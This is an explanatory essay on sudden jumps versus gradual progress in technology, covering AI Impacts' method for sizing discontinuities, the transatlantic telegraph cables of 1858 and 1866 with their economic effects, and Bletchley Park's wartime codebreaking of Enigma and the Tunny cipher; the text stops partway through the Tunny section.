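# Sudden jumps and gradual progress in computing and science

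## What a sudden jump is and how to measure one

Discontinuous progress is an abrupt advance in some measure of technical performance, far beyond what the earlier record would suggest. Most measures improve by small steps most of the time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* estimates that the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, carried short messages at a speed that the earlier trend, set by ships, would have taken another 2,085 years to reach. Computer chess improved gradually. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no advance worth more than ten years of progress in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018, a period that includes the computer Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

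AI Impacts is a research project whose founders came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley. For several years from about 2015 it collected historical jumps, and it offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, as Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported. Its main interest was the future of artificial intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a large jump on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with a person's range of abilities) would make it easier for one party to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. It would also make it more likely that a great deal depends on a single deployment, with little warning. Researchers disagreed about whether to expect such a jump. Some leaned towards gradualism, the view that important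 technologies usually improve in many small steps, with weaker versions arriving first. The history of other technologies offered a starting estimate of how likely a jump was, which evidence particular to AI could raise or lower.

### The terms

A metric is a quantity whose progress someone tracks, such as the speed of a message or the error rate on a test. Its trend is the path its record values followed before a given event. A discontinuity, or jump, is a single event that moves the metric far beyond its trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years earlier the new value arrived than it would have at the previous rate of progress. A jump of 10 to 100 years is moderate, and one of at least 100 years is large. Anything under 10 years does not count as a jump.

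A jump is robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it reaches the new value. Without a clear trend, sparse or noisy data can show enormous jumps that may not have happened. For example, two little-known cotton gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend in pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, but AI Impacts thinks both results could easily arise because we don't know what earlier machines could do.

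A change of rate is a lasting speed-up in a metric's growth, and it may occur with or without a jump. In 1987 a new superconductor (a material that carries current without resistance when cold enough) raised the record working temperature by 140 years' worth of progress at once. Around that time, the record also went from rising by 0.41 kelvin a year to rising by 5.7. Growth in the land speed record sped up even more sharply when jet-propelled cars arrived, from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164. Yet no single run was more than ten years ahead of a straight line drawn through all the records, because the fast runs came so close together that each added only a little to the record.

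A threshold effect occurs when steady improvement in one quantity produces a sudden change in another once the first passes a minimum. For example, even a very fast plane could not hold the record for a non-stop Atlantic crossing until it had enough range to fly the whole way.

### The procedure

AI Impacts began by gathering around ninety suggestions of possible sudden jumps from readers, questions posted on Facebook and Quora, the bounty, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. For each suggestion, it then looked for a metric with usable historical data. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that even a machine as simple as a cotton gin can be measured in many ways, including cotton cleaned per day, cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, and the number of injured workers. The researchers passed over metrics,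 such as the number of live fish in Times Square, that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons.

They recorded the best performance they were confident of at each date. If a value lay somewhere between 10 and 12, they entered 10. If they knew only that an improvement came between 2010 and 2015, they entered it in 2015.

The researchers then estimated the trend, reconsidering it at every data point using only earlier data. They had to choose a shape for the curve and a start date. For example, if a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, a straight line from 1967 is a better basis for judging a record set in 1992 than anything that starts in 1900. They calculated the yearly rate as the average rate of change between the first and last points of the chosen period, not as the slope of a line of best fit.

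Each new record then gets a size:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed since the last value

AI Impacts gives an example in which the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new development then reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed since the last record, so the jump is 95 years.

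Because of the subtraction at the end, the formula returns zero if a metric stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in a day. The method measures progress ahead of schedule, and such a catch-up only puts the metric back on schedule, however startling it may have been to people at the time.

Measuring a jump also requires at least two earlier points, because one point has no slope. A single leap does not change the forecast, because AI Impacts generally recognised a new, faster trend only from the third point, after two surprises in a row. So when progress speeds up for good, the second advance can also register as a huge jump. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 metres, stood far above any earlier structure, and the next record-holder, at Meidum, also comes out as a large jump. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) accepts only the Djoser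 jump as robust, because it was unclear what the trend should have been after such a leap.

### The answer depends on the curve

The formula above assumes a straight line, with the metric gaining the same number of units every year. Many technologies grow exponentially instead, by the same percentage every year. For these the calculation is the same, except that logarithms replace the raw values, because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity does rise by a fixed amount each year:

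size in years = log(new value ÷ last value) ÷ earlier yearly rise in the logarithm − years elapsed

Suppose the metric in the 600-unit example stood at 500 units fifty years before it reached 600. A straight-line trend still rises two units a year and gives a jump of 95 years. An exponential trend grows about 0.37 percent a year, and at that rate the climb from 600 to 800 would take 79 years. The actual climb took five years, so the jump by this measure is 74 years.

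A hyperbolic trend accelerates even faster, because its percentage growth rises as the metric rises. The curve goes to infinity at a definite date. In the simplest version, one divided by the value falls by a fixed amount each year until it reaches zero. The three curves give three different jump sizes for the same invented numbers.

| Assumed trend | What changes by a fixed amount each year | Size of the jump |
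| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | The value | 95 years |
| Exponential | The logarithm of the value | 74 years |
| Hyperbolic | One divided by the value | 57.5 years |

AI Impacts treated trends as linear or exponential unless they were very clearly something else, and leaned towards exponential when in doubt. This is the cautious choice for a rising metric, because jumps look smaller against an exponential trend than against a linear one.

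With numbers like these the choice of curve hardly matters, because the jump is moderate on all three. But it matters a great deal for the *Great Eastern*, the iron steamship that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched in 1858. It was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest battleships as a stand-in. This seems fair, because the largest ship in the world three years before the *Great Eastern*, the *Persia*, was only slightly bigger than the navy's biggest. The trend for all ships therefore cannot have been much steeper than the navy's.

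The navy's record rose from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, by an old measure of cargo capacity calculated from a ship's length and width. That averages about 0.43 percent a year. At that rate, growth from 3,853 tons to the *Great Eastern*'s 22,990 would take 419 years. It took three, so the jump is 416 years. Using displacement (the weight of water a ship pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight), AI Impacts gets 407.

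But the tonnage of the navy's ships roughly followed an unusually steep hyperbola rather than an exponential curve. One divided by the cube of tonnage falls in a nearly straight line, which reaches zero in about 1869. Measured against this trend, the *Great Eastern* was 11 years early by tonnage and 13 by displacement. Those figures are as large as they could be. The tonnage trend reaches infinity in about 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 can be more than 11 years ahead of it, whatever its size.

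The hyperbola fits the warships better. The navy's tonnage record contains eleven moderate jumps between 1637 and 1876 if the trend is exponential, and none if it is hyperbolic. But the hyperbola had to break down within a few years of the *Great Eastern*'s launch, because by then it would have reached infinite ship size, and AI Impacts has no explanation for why ship size should have followed such a curve. Grace keeps the *Great Eastern* on her list of large robust jumps, but specifies that this holds for linear or exponential trends.

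We can also judge the ship without choosing a curve, by measuring how long other shipbuilders took to catch up. Nuño Sempere does this in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study of the same question. No ship was longer than the *Great Eastern* until 1899, 41 years later, which is good evidence that she was far ahead of what other shipbuilders were doing. But this delay differs from AI Impacts' size in years because it depends on what happened afterwards, and the *Great Eastern* lost so much money that other shipbuilders had little reason to hurry.

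A straight-line trend can also make a jump look smaller than an exponential trend does. Sempere looked at the time needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was one year ahead of trend if record times fall by a fixed number of hours a year (a straight line), and 27.5 years ahead if they fall by a fixed percentage (an exponential). The straight line gives the smaller figure because it was already heading for zero, and Sempere notes that it would eventually have predicted negative travel times. The switch from sailing expeditions to liners and trains, around 1870, was 740 years ahead of the straight line and 1,986 years ahead of the exponential.

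Measuring in years also makes the same improvement count for more in a field where progress had been slow, which matters for computing. A gain of 10 percent in something that grows by 0.1 percent a year is a jump of about 95 years. A tenfold gain in something that doubles every year is worth a little over three years, which is too small to count as a jump.

### The answer depends on the metric

Suppose a mill's best loom weaves 100 metres of cloth a day, and the record has been rising by two metres a year. One year after the last record, an inventor installs a loom that weaves 300 metres a day. The gain of 200 metres equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and subtracting the year that passed gives a jump of 99 years. But the new loom costs £30 a day to run, while the old one cost £10, so both produce ten metres of cloth per pound. If cloth per pound had also been improving steadily,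 the formula gives minus one year on that measure, because a year has passed without any improvement. The new loom would be a major advance for an owner with an urgent order, but an owner concerned with costs might not buy it.

The same development can show a large jump by one measure and a small jump, or none, by another, and both measurements can be correct. The *Great Eastern* was not quite twice as long as the ships before her but several times heavier, so she was a smaller jump in length than in weight. In telecommunications, the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic has made jumps equal to more than a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of ten years or more since 1840 in the bandwidth-distance product, which multiplies the amount of information a line can carry by how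 far it can carry it.

A claim that a technology "was discontinuous" is incomplete until it names a metric. It also helps to know whether anyone cared about that metric beforehand, because with enough freedom to choose the metric, someone could make almost any invention look either sudden or gradual.

### First devices of their kind

The formula divides by the earlier rate of progress, so it has no finite answer when that rate is zero. AI Impacts gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. On the first day of production, the number of Xootrs in the world presumably went from zero to one, which the formula would count as infinitely many years of progress in one step. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because zero has no logarithm. AI Impacts excludes such cases. Every metric that starts at zero has one, so counting them would not help measure how often progress already under way suddenly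 jumps.

The first device of its kind can still produce a measurable jump on a broader metric that has a history. Transatlantic telegraphy had no trend before 1858, but transatlantic messaging did, because ships had been carrying letters for centuries. AI Impacts argues that such a metric will nearly always exist for important inventions, since people will have been pursuing the same end by other means. It finds it hard to imagine, for example, AGI transforming the economy without a jump in something people already measured, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

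That seems right about general ends such as profit or speed. It helps less where nobody recorded how well the older means worked. In those cases the first machine may well have been a leap, but there is no earlier trend to compare it with, so any estimate of its size in years of progress would be made up.

### How far to trust the results

AI Impacts acknowledges weaknesses in its method. Its researchers chose the shape and starting date of each trend and judged whether each jump was robust. They also went looking for jumps, so their cases are not a representative sample of technology, and their totals give only a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends.

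The data vary in quality. The warship tonnages come from a Wikipedia table that the researchers spot-checked but did not vet thoroughly, and the message speeds come from various online sources that they vetted about as little. The telecommunications study has carried a notice since January 2023 that it contains uncorrected errors, although AI Impacts thinks they probably don't change its conclusion. The ship study's summary reports eleven moderate jumps in the navy's tonnage, but its main text reports ten, above a table that lists eleven.

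Even in a tidy dataset, a single jump can have two causes. The largest departure from the trend in the chess ratings, equal to four years of progress at the previous rate, came in 2008. At about that time, the Swedish association that compiles the ratings moved some programs to a faster computer, and Deep Rybka 3, a much stronger program, took the lead. AI Impacts attributes the rise partly to each.

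These problems matter more for small jumps than for large ones. A wrong date or a misread tonnage could easily turn a jump of twelve years into one of eight, which would remove it from the count, but it would barely change a jump of two thousand years. Grace expects that more work would produce many small corrections. She would not be surprised if one or two entries on her list of large robust jumps changed, but she would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

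## The transatlantic telegraph, 1858 and 1866

Before August 1858, every message between Europe and North America crossed the ocean by ship. *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable* (Hunt, 2020) reports that in the 1850s urgent news from England took about ten days to reach New York by steamship. A ship could save a day or two by stopping at Halifax, Nova Scotia, and sending its news ahead by overland telegraph, and many businesses paid well to get the news sooner.

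Ships had been getting faster slowly. Columbus's second voyage, in 1493, averaged 5.8 knots. By 1858 the record was about 14 knots, which Grace converts to a crossing of about nine days. In 1884 the liner *Oregon* reached 18.6 knots, so even in the age of steam the record rose by less than a fifth of a knot a year.

The plan for a cable came from Cyrus Field, a New Yorker who had made a fortune in the paper business and knew almost nothing about telegraphy. In 1854 he met an engineer who wanted to extend the overland telegraph to Newfoundland, to save another day or so. Field looked at his globe and wondered why the line should stop there. A cable from Newfoundland to Ireland would be nearly 2,000 miles long, more than six times the length of any yet laid, and would lie in deeper water. In 1856 he and John Watkins Brett, who had laid a cable across the English Channel, founded the Atlantic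 Telegraph Company in London. They raised £350,000 and promised investors a working line by the next summer. Brunel, the builder of the *Great Eastern*, reportedly thought the job would cost £2 million, which was about right.

### Why a long cable blurs its signals

A submarine cable of the 1850s had a copper wire at its core, insulation of gutta-percha (a natural latex), and iron armour outside. Seawater conducts electricity, so the insulated wire and the water around it store charge along the cable's whole length. When an operator connects a battery, the current has to charge the near end of the cable before much of it reaches the far end. When he disconnects the battery, the stored charge takes time to drain away. A sharp pulse therefore arrives late and stretched out, an effect telegraph engineers called retardation, and pulses sent too close together overlap.

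William Thomson, a professor at Glasgow who later became Lord Kelvin, published a mathematical theory of the effect in 1855. The delay depends on the cable's total resistance multiplied by its total capacitance, the amount of charge it stores at a given voltage. Each of these grows in proportion to length, so their product grows with the square of length:

delay ∝ resistance per mile × capacitance per mile × length²

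Thomson applied this law of squares to a 300-mile cable under the Black Sea, which carried no more than five words a minute. An Atlantic cable of the same thickness would be six times as long and have 36 times the delay, so a single word would take about seven minutes. Making both the wire and its insulation six times as thick would only match the Black Sea cable's speed, because resistance falls as the wire's cross-section grows while capacitance per mile stays the same. The thicker cable would also need 36 times as much copper and gutta-percha per mile.

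This was a serious threat to Field's project, and Wildman Whitehouse, a Brighton surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments, set out to remove it. Brett gave him money and access to newly made cables. In 1856 Whitehouse called Thomson's law "a fiction of the schools" and published measurements of how long a current took to appear at the far end of wires of different lengths. The last column below shows the times the law of squares would give, calculated from his measurement for the shortest wire.

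| Length of wire | Delay Whitehouse measured | Delay by the law of squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 83 miles | 0.08 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 498 miles | 0.79 seconds | 2.9 seconds |
| 1,020 miles | 1.42 seconds | 12.1 seconds |

Thomson replied that the measurements were sound but did not test the law. The time at which a current is first detected depends on the battery and the sensitivity of the receiver, and once he allowed for these, he found that the results agreed with his full theory. Whitehouse had also sent current through three separately insulated wires at once, to imitate a single thick wire, and found that the delay nearly doubled. Thomson pointed out that this was a poor imitation, because three such wires have a third of the resistance of one but three times the capacitance, so the product of the two is unchanged. He suggested that the extra delay came from the battery running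 down faster.

Thomson was right about the physics but had been wrong about the Black Sea cable. He now calculated that it could have carried about 100 words a minute with better instruments, and that an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness could carry a letter every 3.5 seconds, or nearly three words a minute, which would be enough to make money. In December 1856 he joined the company's board.

The two men became friendly but developed opposite kinds of equipment. Whitehouse used huge induction coils, which turn a battery's current into brief high-voltage pulses, to send signals through the cable with enough strength to work his receiving relays. Thomson wanted to send weak currents and detect them with a very sensitive receiver. In an ordinary galvanometer, a magnetic needle moves to show a current. In Thomson's mirror galvanometer, the magnet carried a tiny mirror that reflected a beam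 of lamplight onto a scale. The beam acted as a long, weightless pointer, so even a faint current visibly moved the spot of light. An operator could read a signal from a small change in the current without waiting for a strong pulse to build up.

### The cable that worked for a month

A committee of three, none of them a cable engineer, took ten days to recommend a design with 107 pounds of copper per nautical mile. PBS says Thomson and Charles Bright, the company's chief engineer, recommended 392 pounds. According to Hunt, though, Bright may never have formally proposed a heavier wire, although he later said he had favoured nearly four times as much copper. National MagLab attributes the thin wire to Whitehouse, which seems unfair. Whitehouse did think thick wires brought no benefit, but the committee chose the design, and he argued for slightly thicker insulation. He also asked for three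 more months to test samples, and by his account Field answered, "Pooh, nonsense."

The hurry left lasting flaws in the cable. In 1857 Thomson discovered that copper wire from one manufacturer conducted nearly twice as well as wire from another, but by then the company had made 2,500 miles of cable without testing the copper. Part of the cable lay in the sun at Greenwich on some unusually hot days, and its gutta-percha insulation melted along many miles. Workers replaced the worst stretches, but elsewhere the copper had probably sunk off-centre, in places leaving only a thin layer of insulation on one side.

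No ship in 1857 could hold the whole cable, so two warships carried half each. The first attempt to lay it, that August, failed within sight of Ireland. On the second, the cable snapped in deep water after 335 miles, when a workman failed to ease a brake in time. In June 1858, after a storm that nearly capsized one of them, the ships started from mid-ocean instead, and the cable broke three more times. They tried again that summer, and on 5 August the cable reached both shores, to almost everyone's surprise.

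People celebrated in the streets, but the cable barely worked. A 98-word message from Queen Victoria took 16 hours, or about ten minutes a word. Samuel Morse had led investors to expect ten words a minute, and even Whitehouse's disappointing trial through the coiled cable in 1857 had managed twenty words in sixteen minutes. Less than two weeks after the cable was complete, the board dismissed Whitehouse and sent Thomson to take over at the Irish end. Thomson kept the line going for about two more weeks. By early September the insulation had failed and the cable was effectively unusable.

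Whitehouse's induction coils, which had put thousands of volts through the line, got most of the blame for the cable's failure. But *Edward Orange Wildman Whitehouse*, a biographical page on a website about cable history, notes that recent research has found other causes outside his control. Both explanations are probably right, because high voltage is most dangerous where insulation is thin, and this cable already had thin places before the coils were connected.

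### The cable that lasted

Field wanted to try again at once, but the public had lost confidence, and he could not raise the money until 1864. The next year the *Great Eastern*, which could carry a whole Atlantic cable, paid out 1,062 miles before the cable snapped and the end sank. Field formed another company, and in July 1866 the ship finished laying a new cable. Telegrams were passing within about a day of its arrival in Newfoundland. Grace suggests that Field's persistence may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years, though it would have made little difference to the size of either jump.

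The new cable was about twice as heavy as the old one. Engineers had also learned to measure a cable's electrical properties while making it. Thomson had begun this in 1857, when he persuaded the board to require high-conductivity copper in the contract for the replacement lengths. Hunt believes this was the first contract to specify a cable's electrical qualities. By the mid-1860s, British engineers shared a system of tests and units, and Thomson's approach had won out over Whitehouse's.

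According to *Transatlantic cable handled 8 words a minute in 1866*, a post on Pingdom's company blog, the line carried eight words a minute and at first cost $10 a word, with a minimum of ten words. That speed was nearly eighty times that of the Queen's message. The cable's extra weight can't explain much of the increase, because by Thomson's law doubling both the copper and the insulation would only double the speed. Most of the improvement probably came from insulation without faults and from better ways of sending and receiving.

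### How large the jumps were

AI Impacts puts the 1858 jump at 2,085 years and the 1866 jump at 1,335 years, both for a message of 140 characters. A rough calculation shows that figures this large depend on assuming that ship speeds grew linearly. A message of that length has about 23 words, which would have taken nearly four hours to send at the speed of the Queen's message. Covering almost 2,000 miles in that time means averaging about 460 knots, compared with a steamship's 14. Ships that gained 0.18 knots a year would have needed about 2,500 years to reach that speed. If their speed had instead grown exponentially, by the 1.1 percent a year that separates 14 knots in 1858 from 18.6 in 1884, they would have needed about 320 years, which is still a large jump.

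At the 1866 cable's speed of eight words a minute, the same message takes about three minutes, which is equivalent to about 36,000 knots. The first jump is barely visible on a graph that includes this cable. Yet the second jump is smaller when measured in years of progress at the earlier average rate, apparently because the 1858 cable had raised that average. With the 1858 cable included, the average since 1841 is about 26 knots a year and the jump is roughly 1,350 years, close to the published figure. Measured against the steamships alone, it would be about 200,000 years. Because the estimate varies this much, it is safer to say that both jumps were very large than to rely on their exact sizes or on which was larger.

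The length of the message matters even more. At 98 words in 16 hours, the 1858 cable carried about 147 words a day. A ship took nine or ten days to cross, however much mail it had on board. In nine and a half days the cable could have carried about 1,400 words. As Grace points out, anything longer would have arrived sooner by ship, so the first cable was no improvement for a long newspaper report. In the same time the 1866 cable could have carried about 109,000 words, the length of a novel, but sending them would have cost more than a million dollars at the opening price.

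### A smooth record in the same field

The bandwidth-distance product of telecommunications lines rose without a comparable jump. AI Impacts took its figures from a published chart of the main telecommunications technologies between 1840 and 2015. Growth accelerated throughout that period, closely following a double exponential, a curve whose percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. No advance came more than ten years ahead of that curve.

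As with ship size, the result depends partly on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. On an ordinary exponential trend, optical fibre arrived 27 years early. AI Impacts prefers a double exponential because it fits better. It also suspects that the chart exaggerates the jump by leaving out the better copper cables and the poorer early fibres, which probably differed by no more than a factor of two. At the growth rate of the time, about 11 percent a year, a twofold improvement would have taken about six years. The capacity of transatlantic cables doesn't show a jump of more than ten years' progress between 1956 and 2018 either, though it grew unusually fast during the dot-com boom, from 1996 to 2001.

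A comparison of three early cables shows that this is compatible with the two enormous jumps in message speed. Words per minute multiplied by miles is a crude version of the bandwidth-distance product.

| Cable | Words per minute | Miles | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black Sea, by 1855 | 5 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Atlantic, 1858 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Atlantic, 1866 | 8 | 2,000 | 16,000 |

By this measure, the 1858 cable was worse than an existing one. The 1866 cable was about ten times better than the Black Sea line as its operators ran it, but only about half as good as Thomson thought that line could be with good instruments.

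The two metrics also compare the cables with different technologies. The time a message took to cross the Atlantic compares them with ships, the only alternative, while the bandwidth-distance record compares them only with other telegraphs, which had been working on land for years. In October 1856 Whitehouse and Bright had already sent 270 pulses a minute through a 2,000-mile circuit of underground lines in Britain. The jump in message speed was a threshold effect, because a cable can't carry messages across an ocean until it reaches the other side, and it then competes at once with a nine-day voyage. AI Impacts had expected a metric confined to the Atlantic to be more likely to jump, because it excludes methods that work only on land or over short distances.

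### What faster news did to the cotton trade

The 1858 cable was too slow and short-lived to be much use to merchants. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, studied how the opening of the 1866 cable affected the raw cotton trade between New York and Liverpool. Cotton made up more than half of American exports, and newspapers in both ports printed daily prices for the same grade. They also printed the latest price from across the ocean, with its date, so Steinwender could tell how old the merchants' information was each day.

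Her data cover 604 working days, from a year before the cable opened to a year after. The timing helps the analysis because, after so many failures, merchants could not have planned around the date of a success. The average age of news from Liverpool fell from 10.03 working days to 1.31.

| | Year before the cable | Year after the cable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap between Liverpool and New York prices | 2.56 pence a pound | 1.65 pence a pound |
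| Average daily exports, New York to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

The average price gap fell by 35 percent, and its variance, which measures how widely it swung from day to day, fell by 93 percent. Exports rose by 37 percent.

Before the 1866 cable, slow news kept cotton prices in Liverpool and New York apart. At the end of September 1865, demand from the mills pushed the Liverpool price up by 12 percent in two days. New York merchants did not find out until a steamer arrived on 9 October. The New York price then jumped, and exports rose.

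The main difficulty with a before-and-after comparison is that the American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, so trade might have been recovering anyway. Steinwender controls for the amount of cotton reaching New York and for transport costs, and the results hold. She also uses variation in how long news took to arrive. Before the cable, winds made some steamers late and others early, and after it opened, the line occasionally failed for a few days. Across the two years, each extra day of delay is associated with a variance about 23 percent higher. When she accounts for the overall change between the two years, the estimate falls to about 15 percent and is no longer clearly different from zero.

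The prices that merchants reacted to provide better evidence. Before the cable, New York prices followed the Liverpool price brought by the latest steamer and did not respond to the previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York could yet know. After the cable opened, they followed the telegraphed price rather than the one a steamer would have brought. A general recovery from the war is unlikely to explain that switch.

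To estimate what the delay had cost, Steinwender calculates a minimum loss from shipping too much or too little cotton:

loss ≥ (price gap after transport costs)² ÷ (2 × (slope of demand + slope of supply))

Here the gap is between the New York price when the cotton leaves and the Liverpool price when it arrives, and the slopes measure how much prices change with the quantity traded. Because the gap is squared, one that alternates between zero and four pence costs twice as much as a steady gap of two pence. About three-quarters of the estimated benefit came from smaller swings, which means cotton was reaching Liverpool at better times.

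Her estimate of the yearly loss falls from about £838,000 to £109,000. The saving equals about 8 percent of the value of the cotton exports (plausible range 4 to 13 percent), and one year's saving is more than a third of what all the attempts to lay an Atlantic cable had cost. Wache (2023) uses the ruggedness of the seabed to separate the effect of telegraph links from other reasons for investing, and estimates that the spread of cables around the world more than doubled the flow of capital from Britain to the countries they reached.

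## Codebreaking at Bletchley Park and the Colossus machines

During the Second World War, Germany used radio to reach armies that cables could not, and enciphered the messages by machine because the enemy could listen in. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, used machines of their own to read the messages. The most advanced was Colossus, which did its first job in February 1944 and which many people call the first programmable electronic computer. It was far faster than anything the codebreakers had used before, but the number of messages they read rose less abruptly, and partly for other reasons.

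### Enigma and the bombes

Most German units used Enigma, a machine about the size of a typewriter. Pressing a key sent a current through three wheels and back, and lit a lamp showing the cipher letter. At least one wheel turned with every key press, so the substitution kept changing. A plugboard also swapped some letters in pairs. To read a message, a codebreaker needed the order of the wheels, their starting positions and the plugboard connections.

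The Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of Enigma's wheels in December 1932, with help from documents that a German official had sold to French intelligence. German operators then enciphered each message's three-letter starting position twice in a row, which linked the first letter of the message to the fourth, the second to the fifth and the third to the sixth. In 1938 the Poles built the bomba, which joined six sets of Enigma wheels and ran through all 17,576 positions (26 × 26 × 26) in about two hours, looking for those that fitted the repetition. They needed one bomba for each of the six orders of the three wheels. That December the Germans issued two more wheels to choose from, which raised the number of orders to 60, and the Poles could not afford ten times as many machines. In July 1939 they told the British and French everything they knew.

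Alan Turing, a Cambridge mathematician, designed a British machine, the bombe, that did not need the repetition, which the Germans dropped from most of their traffic in May 1940. The bombe started from a guess at some of the words in a message. For each wheel position, it assumed that the plugboard swapped a certain pair of letters and followed the consequences through the guessed words. If the same letter ended up with two different partners, the assumption was false, and if every assumption failed, the wheel position was ruled out. Gordon Welchman then pointed out that if the plugboard turns A into B, it must also turn B into A. Wiring this into the bombe gave each assumption more consequences, so the machine stopped at far fewer false positions. The first bombe arrived in March 1940 and the first with Welchman's improvement that August. Copeland's *Colossus* describes hundreds of bombes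 working as a kind of factory.

The machines improved step by step, and each step dealt with a specific limit of the previous machine or a specific change the Germans had made. Nobody has comparable figures over a long enough period to calculate how many years of progress at the earlier rate any step equalled.

### How the Tunny cipher worked

From 1941 Hitler and the German High Command relied increasingly on another machine, made by the Lorenz company, for messages to their army groups. The codebreakers called it Tunny. With Enigma, an operator typed the message while an assistant wrote down the letters that lit up, and a radio operator sent them in Morse code. Tunny was attached to a teleprinter and enciphered and transmitted the message automatically, and a teleprinter at the other end printed the plain German.

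Teleprinter code represents each character by five pulses or gaps, written here as 1s and 0s. Tunny enciphered a character by adding another character to it, one place at a time. Two equal symbols add to 0 and two different symbols add to 1. For example, M is 00111 and N is 00110, so M + N is 00001, which is T. Adding N to T gives M again, so the receiving machine could decipher a message by adding the same characters a second time.

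The characters that Tunny added, called the key, came from twelve wheels. Each wheel had a ring of pins that an operator could set to produce a pattern of 1s and 0s.

| Wheels | Positions on each wheel | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five chi wheels | 41, 31, 29, 26, 23 | One step with every character |
| Five psi wheels | 43, 47, 51, 53, 59 | All step together or all stand still |
| Two motor wheels | 61, 37 | Decide whether the psi wheels step |

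At each step the five chi wheels produced one character (χ) and the five psi wheels produced another (ψ). If P is the plaintext, the ciphertext C is:

C = P + χ + ψ

A codebreaker needed to know the patterns on the wheels, which at first stayed the same for weeks or months, and the starting positions, which were supposed to change with every message. Even when the patterns were known, there were about 16 billion billion combinations of starting positions.

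### The operator's mistake

If an operator sends two messages with the same key, adding the two ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the sum of the two plaintexts. The codebreakers called such a pair a depth. On 30 August 1941 a German operator sent a long message, and the receiving operator asked for it again. The sender reset his wheels to the same starting position and retyped it, using abbreviations and making other small changes. Without these differences, the second message would have been useless to the British.

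John Tiltman, an army officer, took ten days to separate the two texts. He guessed a word in one message, added it to the combined string, and looked for German in the result. For example, adding "geheim" (secret) at one point produced "eratta", which is part of "militaerattache". The retyping also helped him. *General Report on Tunny* (Michie and Good, 2001), a history they wrote with colleagues at the end of the war, records that the two versions were more than a hundred letters out of step by the end. Tiltman could therefore use the text he had already read in one to predict what came next in the other.

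Subtracting the plaintext from the ciphertext left 3,976 characters of pure key. The research section made no progress with it for months because its members assumed that each of the five rows of 1s and 0s was a sum of short repeating patterns. In January 1942, they noticed that stretches of the first row tended to recur at multiples of 41 places. Copeland credits the breakthrough to William Tutte, a young Cambridge graduate who had studied chemistry. Tutte deduced that one wheel had 41 positions and moved regularly. After he removed that wheel's contribution, the remaining sequence nearly repeated every 43 places, but with some symbols stretched out, as if a second wheel sometimes stood still. His colleagues found the same structure in the other four rows and then worked out the motor wheels, though neither they nor Tutte had seen the machine.

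The British were also lucky that the mistake came in 1941. In that year's key, neighbouring symbols in the stretched sequence matched about three-quarters of the time, which made the pattern visible. By March 1942 the Germans had adjusted the pins so that changes and repeats were equally common. That month the research section recovered over a thousand characters of almost perfect key from three messages in depth, but the old method failed on it completely. Michie and Good think the British would probably never have broken Tunny without some key of the earlier kind.

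### Reading messages by hand

In July 1942 the codebreakers read current Tunny traffic for the first time. Each message still began with twelve unenciphered letters, one for the starting position of each wheel, and the text of many messages opened with "Spruchnummer" (message number). The codebreakers could compare hundreds of openings to work out what the letters meant and reconstruct the wheels.

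The same month, Turing found a way to recover wheel patterns from any depth that yielded about 500 characters of key. He added each character of the key to the next one. The result, called the delta, has a 0 wherever a row stays the same and a 1 wherever it changes. While the psi wheels stand still, their delta is 00000, so the delta of the key at those places is the delta of the chi wheels. Using pencil, paper and an eraser, Turing guessed one such place, filled in the wheel values it implied, repeated them at each wheel's known interval, and looked for contradictions.

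Bletchley read nearly every message until October 1942. The Germans then replaced the twelve letters with a number that referred to a codebook, and after that the British could read only depths.

### Two wheels at a time

In November 1942 Tutte found a way to attack a single message, provided that the codebreakers already knew the wheel patterns. He used only the first two of the five rows. Writing Δ for the delta, the encipherment rule becomes:

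Δ(C₁ + C₂) = Δ(P₁ + P₂) + Δ(χ₁ + χ₂) + Δ(ψ₁ + ψ₂)

The codebreaker has the ciphertext on the left and wants the chi term on the right. The other two terms get in the way, but each is 0 more often than 1. The psi term is 0 about 70 percent of the time, because both psi wheels stand still together and often change together. In a sample of German plaintext, the first term was 0 about 63 percent of the time, largely because the operators repeated punctuation characters. The two unwanted terms cancel when both are 0 or both are 1, which happens with probability:

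(0.70 × 0.63) + (0.30 × 0.37) ≈ 0.55

The delta of the first two chi wheels agrees with that of the ciphertext about 55 percent of the time when the wheels' starting positions are correct, compared with about 50 percent when they are wrong.

This difference is small, but it shows up in a long message. In 6,000 characters, a wrong setting should give about 3,000 agreements, typically within 40 or so, and the right setting about 3,300. In 1,000 characters, the right setting's expected lead is only 50, and with so many wrong settings, one of them could easily do as well by chance.

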